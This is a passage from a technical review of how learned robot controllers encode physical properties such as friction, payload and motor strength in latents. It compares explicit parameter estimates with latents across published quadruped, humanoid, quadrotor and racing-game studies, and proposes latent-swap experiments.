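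The baselines are a regression that returns one parameter set for each latent, and random parameters within 50% of the measured values. The table gives the error as a fraction of the maximum motor speed. The correlation is between the two series of commands after a filter has removed fast fluctuations.

| Flight | Random: error, correlation | Regression: error, correlation | Flow matching: error, correlation |
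|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight in 5 s | 0.141, 0.202 | 0.059, 0.077 | 0.032, 0.723 |
| Figure of eight in 10 s | 0.151, 0.080 | 0.064, 0.145 | 0.034, 0.710 |
| Figure of eight in 15 s | 0.154, 0.103 | 0.073, 0.172 | 0.032, 0.775 |
| Hover with off-centre payload | 0.156, 0.205 | 0.064, 0.614 | 0.031, 0.812 |

Flow matching is clearly better on every flight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the regression's averages vary erratically as the latent changes and may not describe any coherent body. This explanation is plausible and supports decoding a distribution instead of a single value.

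It is less clear how much of the match comes from the latent. The conventional controller receives the same commands and measured rotation rates as the policy, so with any reasonable fixed parameters it should reproduce some of the rises and falls. Zhang and colleagues had measured most of the quadrotor's parameters on the bench, but they don't report a replay that holds those values constant. The random baseline is a poor substitute for that test because it draws new parameters ten times a second, which makes its commands jump.

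In the payload test, the quadrotor carried 100 grams hung 10 centimetres from its centre. By the measured parameters, it hovers at about 40% of maximum motor speed when unloaded. The extra weight raises this by 2 percentage points, and the imbalance changes individual motors by about 1.6 points (root mean square). Together, these effects should change the commands by about 0.026 in steady hover, which is less than the decoder's error of 0.031, so the error alone doesn't show that the decoded body includes the payload. The correlation of 0.812 is better evidence because it depends on when the commands rise and fall, but the load also disturbed the rotation rates that both controllers received.

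Even a perfect match wouldn't mean that the decoder had found the right cause. The conventional controller doesn't use drag, motor response time or external torque, so replay can't test seven of the nineteen parameters. An off-centre load exerts a steady torque on the quadrotor, which the policy counters with uneven motor speeds. When the measured rotation already equals the commanded rotation, the conventional controller can produce uneven speeds only if the decoded parameters describe uneven motors. Those parameters would then reproduce the policy's motor commands by describing healthy motors on the loaded side as weak, which would mislead a mechanic.

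Replay is also open-loop. The conventional controller never flies the quadrotor, so its errors can't accumulate. If all four motors ran 2% too fast in hover, thrust would be 4% too high and the quadrotor would climb about 0.8 metres in two seconds unless something corrected it. In replay, the same mistake adds only 0.008 to the error.

The policy's training loss includes a term that rewards reconstructing the physical parameters from z, and the alignment terms pull ẑ towards z. The study therefore shows that one can decode physical parameters from a latent trained to contain them. Repeating it without the reconstruction term would show what the flying task alone leads the latent to encode.

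### Slower motors and vertical pushes

Zhang and colleagues also used the decoded bodies in closed-loop simulations. In one test, they slowed the motors' response by raising the time constant from 0.02–0.04 seconds to 0.05–0.10 seconds. They kept the policy frozen. A program simulated the decoded bodies ten times a second and used them to choose the gains of the higher-level controller that sends commands to the policy. The table gives average errors over 100 random flight paths.

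| Choice of gains | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand, then fixed | 0.705 m | 14.3° |
| Simulations of the nominal body, varied by 20% | 0.584 m | 13.8° |
| Simulations of decoded bodies | 0.546 m | 7.9° |

The improvement in heading is convincing. The 0.038-metre difference in position error between the last two rows is well within chance if the flights are independent, because the errors vary so much between flights. Both rows used the same optimiser, so the better heading suggests that the decoded bodies contain useful information about the altered quadrotor. Comparing the decoded response times with the true ones would show whether that information is about the slower motors.

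In another test, they pushed the simulated quadrotor and compared its motion with that of decoded bodies under the same push. The decoded bodies' sideways motion matched the quadrotor's well, but their vertical motion was too widely spread and shifted from the true path. The same happened with random forces. Bodies that were equivalent under this policy would also respond alike to a vertical push, so some decoded bodies must be wrong in ways that affect flight.

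A flying quadrotor doesn't touch the ground, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that contact may need richer models. Replay would reveal especially little about friction, because a conventional walking controller typically uses the friction coefficient only to limit the force along the ground. Its commands don't depend on the coefficient as long as that force stays well below the limit.

### Moving a latent between doors

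Replay leaves the policy's latent alone. The door experiment in SCOUT changes it, which makes it a more direct test of use. SCOUT's policy shares its latent q with a model that predicts the outcome of each action. After a failed attempt, gradient descent adjusts q to reduce the prediction error, with all network weights frozen:

q ← q − α ∇_q ‖predicted outcome − actual outcome‖²

Here α is the step size. Each door opens in one of four ways: push or pull, on the left or the right. In the transfer test described earlier, Li and colleagues adapted the latent q on three failed attempts at one door, then used it at another closed door that opened the same way. They did this for 236 ordered pairs of doors. The transferred latent made the expert's action about 17 times as likely under the policy as it was without adaptation (geometric mean).

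With the transferred latent, the policy was 91% accurate, compared with 25% by chance. If the pairs cover the four ways of opening reasonably evenly, the latent must contain the way of opening and the policy must act on it. Li and colleagues didn't report transferring a latent from a door that opens differently. If such a transfer made the policy try to push a door that it should pull, it would show directly that the latent determines the choice. They also didn't report a comparison with a random change of equal size.

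Li and colleagues' results on centre of mass are closer to ordinary probing. Their high scores in simulation come from a nonlinear probe. On a real robot arm that lifted and pushed an uneven bar, they used a linear probe and plotted its estimates without giving a score. The estimates start at the same value, because every trial starts with the same latent, and move towards the true centre of mass over successive attempts. Swapping the latents for a left-heavy and a right-heavy bar would show whether the arm's grip moves with the latent.

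### Exchanging friction latents on a quadruped

The equivalent test for a walking robot needs a frozen controller like RMA's and two simulated floors with different friction coefficients, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Payload, motor strength, terrain and commanded speed should be the same on both. The robot has to slip on the low-friction floor, or the two latents will hardly differ.

The method is called activation patching. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes it as replacing an internal representation in one run with the corresponding one from a donor run. For a walking robot, the donor latent has to come from the same phase of the stride. In the earlier example, where the latent circles once per stride at a radius equal to the friction, the latents for these two floors are 0.6 apart at the same phase but 1.0 apart at opposite phases. Swapping latents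 at opposite phases would change the policy's information about the stride as well as the floor.

Take a moment on the slippery floor, with state x and previous action a⁻. The effect of the exchange is

Δ_obs = π(x, a⁻, ẑ_dry) − π(x, a⁻, ẑ_slip)

In simulation, researchers can predict this change beforehand. They take the privileged information e at that moment, alter only the friction entry, and pass both versions through the privileged encoder E:

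Δ_pred = π(x, a⁻, E(e_dry)) − π(x, a⁻, E(e_slip))

If Δ_pred is close to zero, the policy doesn't respond to friction at that moment even when it has the true value. At other moments, the share of the predicted change that appears is

T = (Δ_obs · Δ_pred) / ‖Δ_pred‖²

T is 1 when the exchange produces the whole predicted change and 0 when it produces none. For example, if the predicted change is +0.10 radian at the knee and −0.04 at the hip, and the exchange produces +0.07 and −0.02, T is 0.67.

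These are the main comparisons for a robot on the slippery floor:

| Latent given to the policy | Expected result if the policy acts on friction |
|---|---|
| From the dry floor, same phase | T close to 1 |
| From another run on the slippery floor, same phase | T close to 0 |
| Its own, with a random change as large as the exchange | T spread around 0 |
| From the slippery floor with a heavier payload | A change in action that differs from Δ_pred |

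*Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), a study of humanoid controllers, reports that a small change in the latent can move some joints strongly and others barely at all. A single random change may therefore land in a direction that the policy ignores, and showing that the exchange has a larger effect would prove little. A better comparison uses several hundred random changes, drawn after rescaling the latent so that it varies equally in all directions. In an eight-number latent, these changes will also partly change the encoded friction. If the policy responded linearly, and only to the friction direction, random changes as long as a perfect exchange would typically give a T of about 0.35, positive or negative. The exchange's T has to stand out from this spread.

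A complete exchange also transfers everything else that differs between the floors, such as how hard the legs are working. To test the decoded friction itself, one can make the smallest change in ẑ that moves a linear probe's output from 0.2 to 0.8:

Δz = 0.6 w / ‖w‖²

where w contains the probe's weights. A strong response in the predicted direction would be good evidence that the policy acts on what the probe reads. A weak response would be harder to interpret. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robot policies that take images and instructions, changes along a probe's direction recovered at most three quarters of the effect unless the calculation also included the layers that turn the latent into an action.

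The final step is to let the robot walk with the exchanged latent. RMA's history encoder keeps updating its estimate, so researchers would have to keep replacing it with the donor latent for a stride or two, updating the donor's phase as the legs move. A policy with a recurrent memory may undo a single change. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the memory of policies that solve mazes and play simple games, and the memory soon returned to its usual cycle.

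A robot on the slippery floor should slip more when given the dry-floor latent, but almost any damage to the latent might have this effect. The reverse swap is more informative. A robot on dry ground, given the slippery-floor latent, should adopt its slippery-floor gait even though its feet are not slipping. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists suitable criteria for such an edit: it reaches the intended target, preserves everything else, stays physically valid and is specific. Here, the gait should change as predicted, while a payload probe gives the same reading and the robot stays upright.

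### The closest existing experiments

Nobody appears to have published this exchange for friction on a quadruped. In their ablations, Pan and colleagues trained new policies without parts of the loss, which shows what helps training but not what a finished policy uses. The experiments closest to an exchange were done on humanoids and a robot hand.

To tell whether the decoded properties explain what a controller does, we need measurements like those in *PRISM* (2026), which removes one component at a time from a frozen humanoid policy and measures how far the joint targets move. Removing one component moved them by 0.057 radian, and removing another moved them by 0.025 radian.

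In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for a simulated Unitree G1. The controller has a branch for depth images and a recurrent memory of 3,609 numbers. At 252 recorded moments, they replaced one input or internal state at a time and recomputed the action. Changing the depth input or erasing the depth branch's memory left the action exactly the same. The controller's design includes a path from depth to action, but this path was inactive throughout the tests. A probe on the depth input would therefore have decoded depth perfectly without explaining anything about how the controller walked.

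Erasing the main memory for one step typically moved the most affected joint target by about 0.6 radian. When Guan and colleagues erased it before every step, all 21 runs ended within 1.3 seconds, whereas 19 of 21 succeeded with the memory intact. The controller clearly depends on this memory, but erasing all of it doesn't show which contents matter, because friction, speed and the phase of the stride would all disappear together.

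An older experiment separates these better. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers either erased a policy's memory during a task or changed the simulated physics and left the memory intact. The policy failed more often after the physics changed than after its memory was erased, probably because it kept acting as the old physics required. This suggests that it acts on what it has learned about the physics, although the new physics may also have been harder to handle. Similarly, when the A1 robot running RMA first steps onto oil, its latent still comes from dry ground. Repeating that step in simulation with the oil latent supplied from the start could separate the effect of the outdated latent from the difficulty of the oil itself.

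## Does good control require accurate physical estimates?

Kumar and colleagues hold that the latent only has to lead to the right action. Other researchers train networks to output masses, forces or friction coefficients because they expect better control or want values that people can inspect and other programs can use.

The two positions conflict only over control, since a route planner needs a friction value no matter how well the robot walks without one. It is harder to tell whether more accurate estimates improve walking, because most comparisons change several things at once.

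### RMA's benchmark

Kumar and colleagues compared six controllers in simulation, with three random seeds each and 1,000 episodes per seed. The physical parameters had a 1% chance of changing at each step, so they changed about once a second, and some values fell slightly outside the training ranges.

| Controller | Success | Time to fall | Reward | Distance | Torque | Jerk | Ground impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
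| True latent | 76.2% | 0.86 | 5.23 | 1.35 m | 485 | 86 | 3.90 |
| RMA, estimated latent | 73.5% | 0.85 | 5.22 | 1.34 m | 500 | 93 | 4.27 |
| Trained only to be robust, no latent | 62.4% | 0.80 | 4.62 | 1.13 m | 528 | 122 | 4.20 |
| Explicit parameter estimates | 56.5% | 0.74 | 4.82 | 1.17 m | 566 | 150 | 4.03 |
| RMA without its history encoder | 52.1% | 0.75 | 4.72 | 1.15 m | 524 | 106 | 4.55 |
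| Latent optimised on test runs | 41.7% | 0.65 | 4.17 | 0.95 m | 600 | 163 | 4.02 |

Time to fall is a share of the maximum episode length. Lower values are better in the last three columns. With 3,000 episodes per controller, random variation between episodes shifts the results by about one percentage point. The table doesn't show how much results varied between the three training runs.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the parameters explicitly is difficult and unnecessary. The table supports the claim that it is difficult. It also shows that RMA closes 80% of the gap in success between the robust policy and the policy given the true latent, so a better estimate could add at most 2.7 points with this policy. In that sense, explicit estimates were unnecessary here.

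Accurate parameter estimates could still be useful. The true latent is computed from the true parameters, so a system that estimated all seventeen perfectly could pass them through the same encoder and reach 76.2%. The baseline reached only 56.5% because its estimates were wrong, or because its policy handled wrong estimates badly.

The network's task was also unusually hard. Twelve of the seventeen numbers it had to estimate are motor strengths, whose effects are hard to distinguish from those of payload, and friction can't be estimated unless the feet slip. If training rescaled all seventeen numbers and weighted them equally, motor strengths received 71% of the weight in the loss. Without rescaling, payload and friction would dominate the loss because they vary over a much wider numerical range. Neither approach makes the network prioritise reducing the errors that make a robot fall.

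Averaging does more damage to a friction coefficient than to a latent, too. Suppose the privileged encoder outputs 1 for friction below 0.3 and 0 for anything higher, because the gait only has to change on slippery floors. A robot's recent motion leaves a 20% chance that friction is 0.1 and an 80% chance that it is somewhere above 0.3, with an average of 2.4. The best friction estimate under squared error is then

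0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.94

A policy trained on true friction values would treat 1.94 as excellent grip. The best latent estimate, 0.2, retains some information about the risk of slipping. A latent can therefore be the better regression target even when friction is what matters. An explicit estimator could avoid the problem by outputting the probability that the floor is slippery instead of an average friction coefficient.

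### Five named parameters instead of seventeen

Explicit estimates can beat RMA's latent when there are fewer quantities to estimate. In *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Go1 to run past obstacles at up to about 2.7 metres per second. Their system, BAS, uses the last 50 observations to estimate payload mass, friction and the shift of the centre of mass along three axes. These estimates feed both the running policy and a separate network that predicts collisions and switches to a more cautious policy when necessary. Their listed training ranges include payloads up to 12 kilograms but no variation in motor strength, which makes mass easier to estimate than in RMA.

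| Controller in simulation | Estimation loss | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAS | 0.323 | 1.11% | 93.84% |
| BAS before its last round of estimator training | 0.570 | 3.10% | 92.48% |
| Policy trained on true parameters, estimator trained alongside | 1.955 | 3.71% | 91.10% |
| Policy trained on true parameters, estimator trained afterwards | 1.511 | 6.21% | 88.20% |
| Policy trained only on estimates | 5.008 | 16.31% | 52.30% |
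| Latent learned from history by reinforcement | Not applicable | 5.64% | 90.50% |
| RMA's latent | Not applicable | 12.51% | 80.12% |
| No adaptation | Not applicable | 14.84% | 63.83% |

The full system's lead over RMA, 1.11% against 12.51%, overstates the benefit of estimating named parameters. BAS also trains its policy and estimator together, then retrains the estimator on runs that alternate between the two policies. The version whose estimator was trained after the policy is closer to RMA's two-phase training, and it still had half as many collisions as RMA with its latent.

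Collisions mostly rise with estimation loss, which is some evidence that accuracy matters. But the estimator trained after the policy led to more collisions than the one trained alongside it, despite being more accurate (a loss of 1.511 against 1.955). The policies differ as well as the estimators, so the table can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the estimates with random numbers from the same distribution. BAS then collided in every run, while random latents raised the RMA version's collision rate only from 12.51% to 19.37%. They take this as a sign that BAS adapts more and relies less on caution. The result shows that BAS acts on its estimates, but it also suggests that the RMA version made little use of its latent, so it may have been a weak example of the method. BAS with random estimates did far worse than a policy with no adaptation, so a policy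 that relies on named parameters can be dangerous when its estimates of them are badly wrong.

On a real Go1, BAS completed 26 of 32 obstacle runs, while the controller without adaptation completed 11. Zhong and colleagues caution that the estimated values may differ from the real ones, especially for friction, and they mainly check whether the estimates move in the right direction. The trials are therefore evidence for estimates that rank conditions correctly, but not for accurate estimates.

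### Narrow beams and one-sided loads

Accurate estimates should matter more in a task with little room for error than in ordinary walking. In *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026), a Go2 crosses narrow beams with sandbags in a basket on its back. One of LOAD's two recurrent networks estimates the trunk's inertial parameters (mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia), and the other outputs six unlabelled numbers and learns only from the reward.

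Ren and colleagues trained six teachers, one for each combination of having or lacking the unlabelled numbers and having no, estimated or true inertial parameters. They then trained deployable students from three of these teachers. The teachers receive an exact map of the ground with some added noise, while the students use a depth camera. The table gives success in simulation with all the weight on the left. The student figures are approximate.

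| Unlabelled numbers | Inertial parameters | Teacher, 8 kg, 8 cm beam | Student, 8 kg, 10 cm beam | Student, 6 kg, 8 cm beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 41.7% | Not trained | Not trained |
| No | Estimated | 62.0% | 12% | 2% |
| No | True | 78.6% | Not trained | Not trained |
| Yes | None | 91.7% | 70% | 23% |
| Yes | Estimated (LOAD) | 95.3% | 90% | 63% |

The paper's main comparison, 95.3% against 91.7%, is between teachers, which can't run on the real robot. Each figure comes from 192 trials, so the 3.6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points and could be chance. The students' results are much stronger evidence that the estimates help, with differences of 20 and 40 points over 128 trials per condition. These trials vary the test seed but don't repeat the training, so a lucky training run could still account for part of the difference.

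Tests on the real robot agree with the students' results. With a one-sided load on a 15-centimetre beam, the heaviest payload that Ren and colleagues successfully tested was 9 kilograms for LOAD and 6 kilograms for the version without inertial estimates. On a 10-centimetre beam, the heaviest for LOAD was 6 kilograms, and the other version had no successful test with a payload.

The table also contains good evidence for Kumar and colleagues' position. A teacher with six unlabelled numbers and no inertial parameters (91.7%) did much better than one with the true parameters and no unlabelled numbers (78.6%). The unlabelled numbers probably encode more than a substitute for mass and inertia. For instance, the policy doesn't receive the trunk's sideways velocity, which matters for balancing on a beam and which a recurrent network can infer from recent motion. The comparison is therefore partly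 between policies with and without a general memory.

Accuracy matters more when the policy lacks that memory. Without the unlabelled numbers, replacing estimated parameters with true ones raised success from 62.0% to 78.6%. With the unlabelled numbers, it raised success only from 96.5% to 97.8%, averaged over all 49 combinations of beam and payload. Many of those combinations are easy, so the benefit on the narrowest beams may be larger than this average.

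In 1,024 simulated episodes with 6 kilograms on the left, LOAD quickly identified the sideways shift of the centre of mass, but its estimates of mass and inertia stayed too high throughout the crossing. The estimator may have learned that a strong sideways tilt usually means a heavy load, because the simulator stacked the training payloads at random and rarely put everything on one side. A bias towards the average training payload can't explain the overestimates, because that average was 4 kilograms and would have pulled the estimates down.

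A rough calculation shows why the robot can tolerate this bias. Suppose eight 1-kilogram sandbags lie 8 centimetres left of centre on a Go2 of 15.7 kilograms, in a basket of 0.76 kilograms. The centre of mass of the whole robot moves by

8 × 8 / (15.7 + 0.76 + 8) ≈ 2.6 cm

The edge of an 8-centimetre beam is only 4 centimetres from its middle, so a policy that doesn't account for the shift loses most of its margin. Mistaking the payload for 9 kilograms in the same place changes the result by only 0.2 centimetres. On a beam, the payload's position therefore matters much more than its mass, and it is also easier to infer from the joints.

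### The same network with physical or latent outputs

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind SCOUT, compared the two kinds of estimate by keeping the same network and changing only what it predicts. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, they studied a Go2 with restricted joints or extra weight. They first trained a policy that receives a correct description of the robot's body, then froze it. A recurrent network with attention across the joints uses the last 0.4 seconds of motion to supply the missing part of the description. The explicit version predicts each joint's range, torque limit and nominal position, while the latent version predicts the policy's own encoding of those values.

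In simulation, both versions performed nearly as well as the policy given the correct description over a wide range of joint limits and payloads, and generally better than a policy that maps the history directly to actions. This is good evidence that a robot can adapt to restricted joints with either kind of estimate. It doesn't show whether the same is true for payload, because both versions predict trunk mass explicitly.

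The explicit version's root mean square error was 0.0202 on held-out recordings, against 0.0253 for a simple feed-forward network. Each figure covers all the predicted parameters together, so neither gives the error in kilograms. The recordings cover only 36 bodies, and unless Li and colleagues held out whole bodies, the network was trained on every body in the validation set. The walking tests are a better check because they include payloads between and somewhat beyond those in the recordings.

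The error was lowest with about 50 steps of history, but Li and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. They tested only the explicit version on the real robot, because its estimates are easy to inspect, so these trials don't compare the two kinds of output. In ten trials per condition, adaptation raised the success rate from 0% to 50% with 5 kilograms on the robot's back, and from 30% to 70% with 2.5 kilograms. When they restricted the front right leg to 30% of its range, adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 80%.

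### Optimising one latent for the real world

A controller can also use a latent that isn't inferred from history. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) search for a latent that works well on one particular robot, a humanoid called ToddlerBot that is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms. While ToddlerBot walks on a treadmill, an industrial robot arm holds it by elastic ropes, catches it when it falls and gradually reduces the support.

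One method first trains a policy in 1,000 simulated environments, with a latent computed from each environment's physical parameters. It then freezes the policy and looks for a single latent that earns the highest average reward across all the environments. Finally, it continues to optimise this latent on the real robot, with the policy still frozen. After 20 minutes of real training, the robot walked about twice as fast as before. In tests at a fixed speed, the average vertical force on the arm was 0.95 newtons (about 3% of the robot's weight), compared with 3.65 newtons (about 11%) for the latent from simulation.

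The final latent doesn't have to match any possible mass or friction. The search is also close to retraining the policy, because the latent's 1,024 numbers scale and shift the activity of the policy's hidden layers.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with RMA in simulation, using two ways of feeding the latent to the policy. The table gives the average return.

| How the latent enters the policy | True latent | Estimated from history, as in RMA | One latent for all environments |
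|---|---|---|---|
| As an extra input, as in RMA | 210 | 206 | 207 |
| By scaling and shifting hidden layers | 316 | 10 | 305 |

In the last column, a single latent with no information about the current environment achieved 99% of the true latent's return in the first row and 97% in the second. The physical differences between these environments hardly affected what the robot should do, so this benchmark can't show whether estimating them accurately is worthwhile.

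The return of 10 was almost as bad as a random policy's, even though the history encoder's prediction error was falling during training. Hu and colleagues suspect that the scaled layers amplify small errors in the latent. If so, a latent can be numerically close to the right one and still produce useless actions.

RMA also walked less steadily on the real ToddlerBot, with a torso pitch of 0.212 radians against 0.053 for Hu and colleagues' latent, but that latent had 20 minutes of training on the robot and RMA had none. RMA's own benchmark favoured RMA. The optimised latent came last there with 41.7%, but it needed 40,000 steps of test data and the conditions changed about every 100 steps. Optimising a latent suits a fixed mismatch between the simulator and one robot, but when the floor changes as the robot walks, the controller needs to infer the conditions from recent motion.

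### Where accuracy has been shown to matter

*Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* compares the Tsinghua force estimator with three other controllers under steady pushes of 60 or 80 newtons on the trunk. On average, 94.6% of the simulated robots stayed up for 30 seconds with the estimated force and 94.7% with the true force. The estimator therefore seems accurate enough for balance. Its typical error was 1.4 to 2.8 newtons, measured separately under forces of up to 50 newtons.

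A controller with a latent trained to reconstruct the current observation kept 68.7% of the robots upright, about the same as a policy with no history (68.3%). This is weak evidence against latents in general, because the developers tested only one trained network per method and this latent had no training target related to force.

The same estimator also lets a person lead the robot on a leash, and its errors directly affect the robot's commanded speed. A formula sets that speed at 0.05 metres per second for each newton of horizontal pull above 10 newtons. The estimator's 5.1-newton error on a sideways pull would change the command by about 0.26 metres per second. An unlabelled latent could keep the robot upright just as well, but it couldn't be used in the formula. Similarly, the decoded quadrotor parameters helped to tune another controller.

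In some tasks, the estimated quantity is part of the goal. In *Beyond Robustness*, Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a Go2 to carry a load that slides on a plate and rewarded it for keeping the load still. Their controller estimates the load's position, velocity, mass and friction in addition to a latent. They report that it stabilised the load better than a version that encoded the load's properties only in the latent. The explicit estimate directly gives the policy the load's current movement, which it has to control.

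None of these studies shows that ordinary walking requires accurate physical values, and RMA's benchmark suggests that a good latent leaves little room for improvement. For a one-sided payload on a narrow beam, adding an inertial estimate clearly helped the deployable policy in simulation, most likely because of the weight's sideways position. For fast running between obstacles, estimates of payload, centre of mass and friction helped as a group. No comparison isolates the effect of the friction estimate or tests the accuracy of motor strength estimates.

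A simple experiment is missing in which researchers add a known error to one estimate at a time in a finished controller, such as LOAD, and measure how success falls as the error grows. They could then compare the effect of a 1-kilogram error in mass with that of a 1-centimetre error in the centre of mass by counting how many more crossings fail.

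## How faithful are the latents outside the training conditions?

A history encoder learns to map histories to latents from simulated walks, so its training doesn't determine what it outputs in conditions the simulator never produced. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which adapts trained walking policies to new dynamics, describes encoders like RMA's as learning correlations between history and privileged information without a causal, predictive understanding of the dynamics. Those correlations may not hold outside the training range, and a robot's continuing to walk there doesn't show whether they do.

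### Four kinds of unfamiliar condition

When a property goes beyond the range an encoder was trained on, the encoder may extrapolate or saturate. Suppose it has learned to infer payload from how far the joints stop short of their target positions, and training covered 0 to 6 kilograms. With a 12-kilogram load, a probe on its latent will read about 12 if the encoder extrapolates, whereas an encoder that saturates will produce the same latent for every load above 6 kilograms. The network's last layer affects which is possible. RMA's history encoder ends in a linear layer, so its eight numbers have no fixed limit. The student network of Lee and colleagues passes each of its 64 numbers through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1, so a number already close to 1 can hardly increase further when the load is heavier.

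A combination of conditions can be absent from training even when each value is within its training range. RMA's simulator varies the strength of each motor between 0.9 and 1.1. If it draws the twelve strengths independently, all of them fall below 0.92 about once in 10¹² draws, and training contains only about 5 million. A drained battery that weakened every motor to 0.91 would therefore almost certainly create a combination that training did not include. The encoder might then output the latent of the most similar training condition. That could be a payload, because an unloaded A1 with all motors at 0.91 sags about as much as one with normal motors and 1.2 kilograms on its back.

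RMA's simulator never varied the softness of the ground, and its privileged information has no entry for it, so no latent was trained to represent foam or mud. On such ground the encoder still has to output a latent, most likely one that represents a familiar condition with a similar history. Xu and colleagues' map shows an example from simpler simulated bodies, where unseen damping values are ordered along a scale learned from mass.

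**A changed gait or command.** A robot that steps sideways loads its hips differently, and an encoder trained on forward walking might encode this as a sideways push. Smaller gait changes occur when the controller uses the estimated latent instead of the true one, because the estimate contains errors. *Feeling Through the Load*, like RMA, therefore also trains the encoder on walks that use its own estimates.

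Commands can also fall outside the training conditions. *Contact-conditioned learning of multi-gait locomotion policies* (2024) trained a biped's policies only on forward and backward walking, then commanded 0.5 metres per second in many directions. Policies that received contact information could walk sideways. The test measured speed and survival, which show how well the policies handled the new commands but not what an encoder would have inferred.

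### Twelve kilograms on an A1, ten on an ANYmal

Kumar and colleagues trained RMA with payloads of 0 to 6 kilograms, and their simulated benchmark extended the range only to 7. On the real A1, they loaded up to 12 kilograms, the robot's own weight, and had it walk 3 metres. They ran five trials per condition and report a high success rate up to the full load. The manufacturer's controller began to perform worse at 8 kilograms. RMA's base policy without its history encoder rarely fell, but failed to move forward with more than 8 kilograms.

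The last comparison suggests that the estimated latent helped, but it doesn't show that the latent represented 12 kilograms. An encoder that saturated at 6 kilograms could have helped too, because the base policy also receives the joint angles and its previous action, and can raise its targets when the joints sag. Some plotted latent entries shifted under a thrown load, but this doesn't settle the question because that load was 5 kilograms, within the training range. A simulation could test for saturation by holding the latent at its average value for 6 kilograms while the robot carries 12. If the robot walked equally well, it wouldn't need an estimate of the weight above 6 kilograms.

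Lee and colleagues attached a 10-kilogram load to ANYmal, 22.7% of the robot's weight, although their simulator had never included a payload. The robot still crossed steps up to 13.4 centimetres high, while an older controller couldn't cross any step with the load. On flat ground it kept to about 0.4 metres per second in all eight commanded directions, with an average heading error below 10 degrees.

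The teacher's latent inputs included the external force on the trunk but not payload mass. When Lee and colleagues applied their decoder under the 10-kilogram load, it produced a downward force, a reasonable output for a network that had never encountered a payload. But they show the force as an arrow, with no value to compare with the load's weight of 98 newtons. The decoder result is evidence that the network represented the load as a familiar disturbance, while the step result shows only that the controller tolerated the load.

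A heavy load can still be within a controller's training range. In *PointWalker* (2026), an X30 quadruped climbs stairs carrying 50 kilograms, or 91% of its weight, but its training range extended to exactly that load. A much lighter load can be out of range if the training was narrower. For example, an 8.5-kilogram load weighs 83 newtons, so it would be unfamiliar to a force estimator trained on forces of up to 70 newtons.

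Researchers have inferred from how well a robot walks that its controller's latents are accurate. *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) extended the ranges of a biped's terrain parameters by 20%, found that success stayed high on most terrains, and concluded that the latent encodes unseen terrain robustly. However, a policy that tolerates errors in the latent could produce the same result. In *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025), Guo and Gao trained controllers for quadrupeds and six-legged robots in only a few dynamic settings, and the controllers also worked in several unseen settings. Guo and Gao attribute this to the design of the network rather than an elaborate adaptation method.

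### Unfamiliar cars

SPARC has been compared with RMA over a much wider set of unfamiliar conditions, though in a racing game and not on a legged robot. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) train a privileged encoder and a history encoder in one phase. The history encoder still minimises the squared distance to the privileged latent, which keeps changing because both encoders learn together.

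One experiment ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their physical features were, then used the most ordinary 80% for training and the rest for testing. Another varied a single car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, and between 50% and 150% in testing. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar cars or settings with a completed lap, averaged over three training runs.

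| Controller's input at test time | Power and mass | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 98.8 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Observation and raw history | 98.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA | 99.2 | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| SPARC | 99.9 | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| True features of the car | 99.3 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

SPARC did best overall among the controllers that didn't receive the car's true features. But when the car's power and mass were altered, a controller with no history completed 98.8% of the settings. It had little opportunity to identify the car, so completing a lap is very weak evidence that a controller has identified it. The SPARC and RMA percentages for that test correspond to one and eight failures in 960 runs, respectively.

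On Catalunya Rallycross, the controller with the true features completed a lap with every familiar car, but with only 85.3% of the unfamiliar ones. The observation-only controller succeeded with all of them. Neither receives a history, so the difference comes from providing the true features. The policy probably responds badly to feature values it never encountered in training. If so, identifying an unfamiliar car accurately can make the controller worse, and an encoder that outputs the nearest familiar car might be safer. This isn't a general rule, because the true features helped on the Nürburgring.

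Grooten and colleagues also varied the wind in simulations of three simple walking or hopping bodies, which they tested over a range twice as wide as in training. SPARC's average return in unfamiliar wind was higher than RMA's for all three bodies, but with five training runs per method, each difference was less than 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

The SPARC paper suggests that SPARC beats RMA because its history encoder learns from many versions of the privileged encoder, while RMA's learns from one and may fit its peculiarities. This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports only lap times, completed laps and returns. It doesn't compare the estimated latent with the privileged one on unfamiliar cars or decode a car's mass from the latent.

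### Off-centre loads on a real quadruped

Youngquist and Zhang, in *RINA*, correct a conventional controller on a real Go1 instead of training a new walking policy. Their network takes the robot's state and previous torque command, together written x, and outputs 16 numbers Ψ(x). A matrix of mixing coefficients M turns these into a torque correction for each joint. While the robot walks, the method chooses the coefficients that best explain the last five time steps:

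M = argmin Σ_k ‖y_k − Ψ(x_k) M‖²

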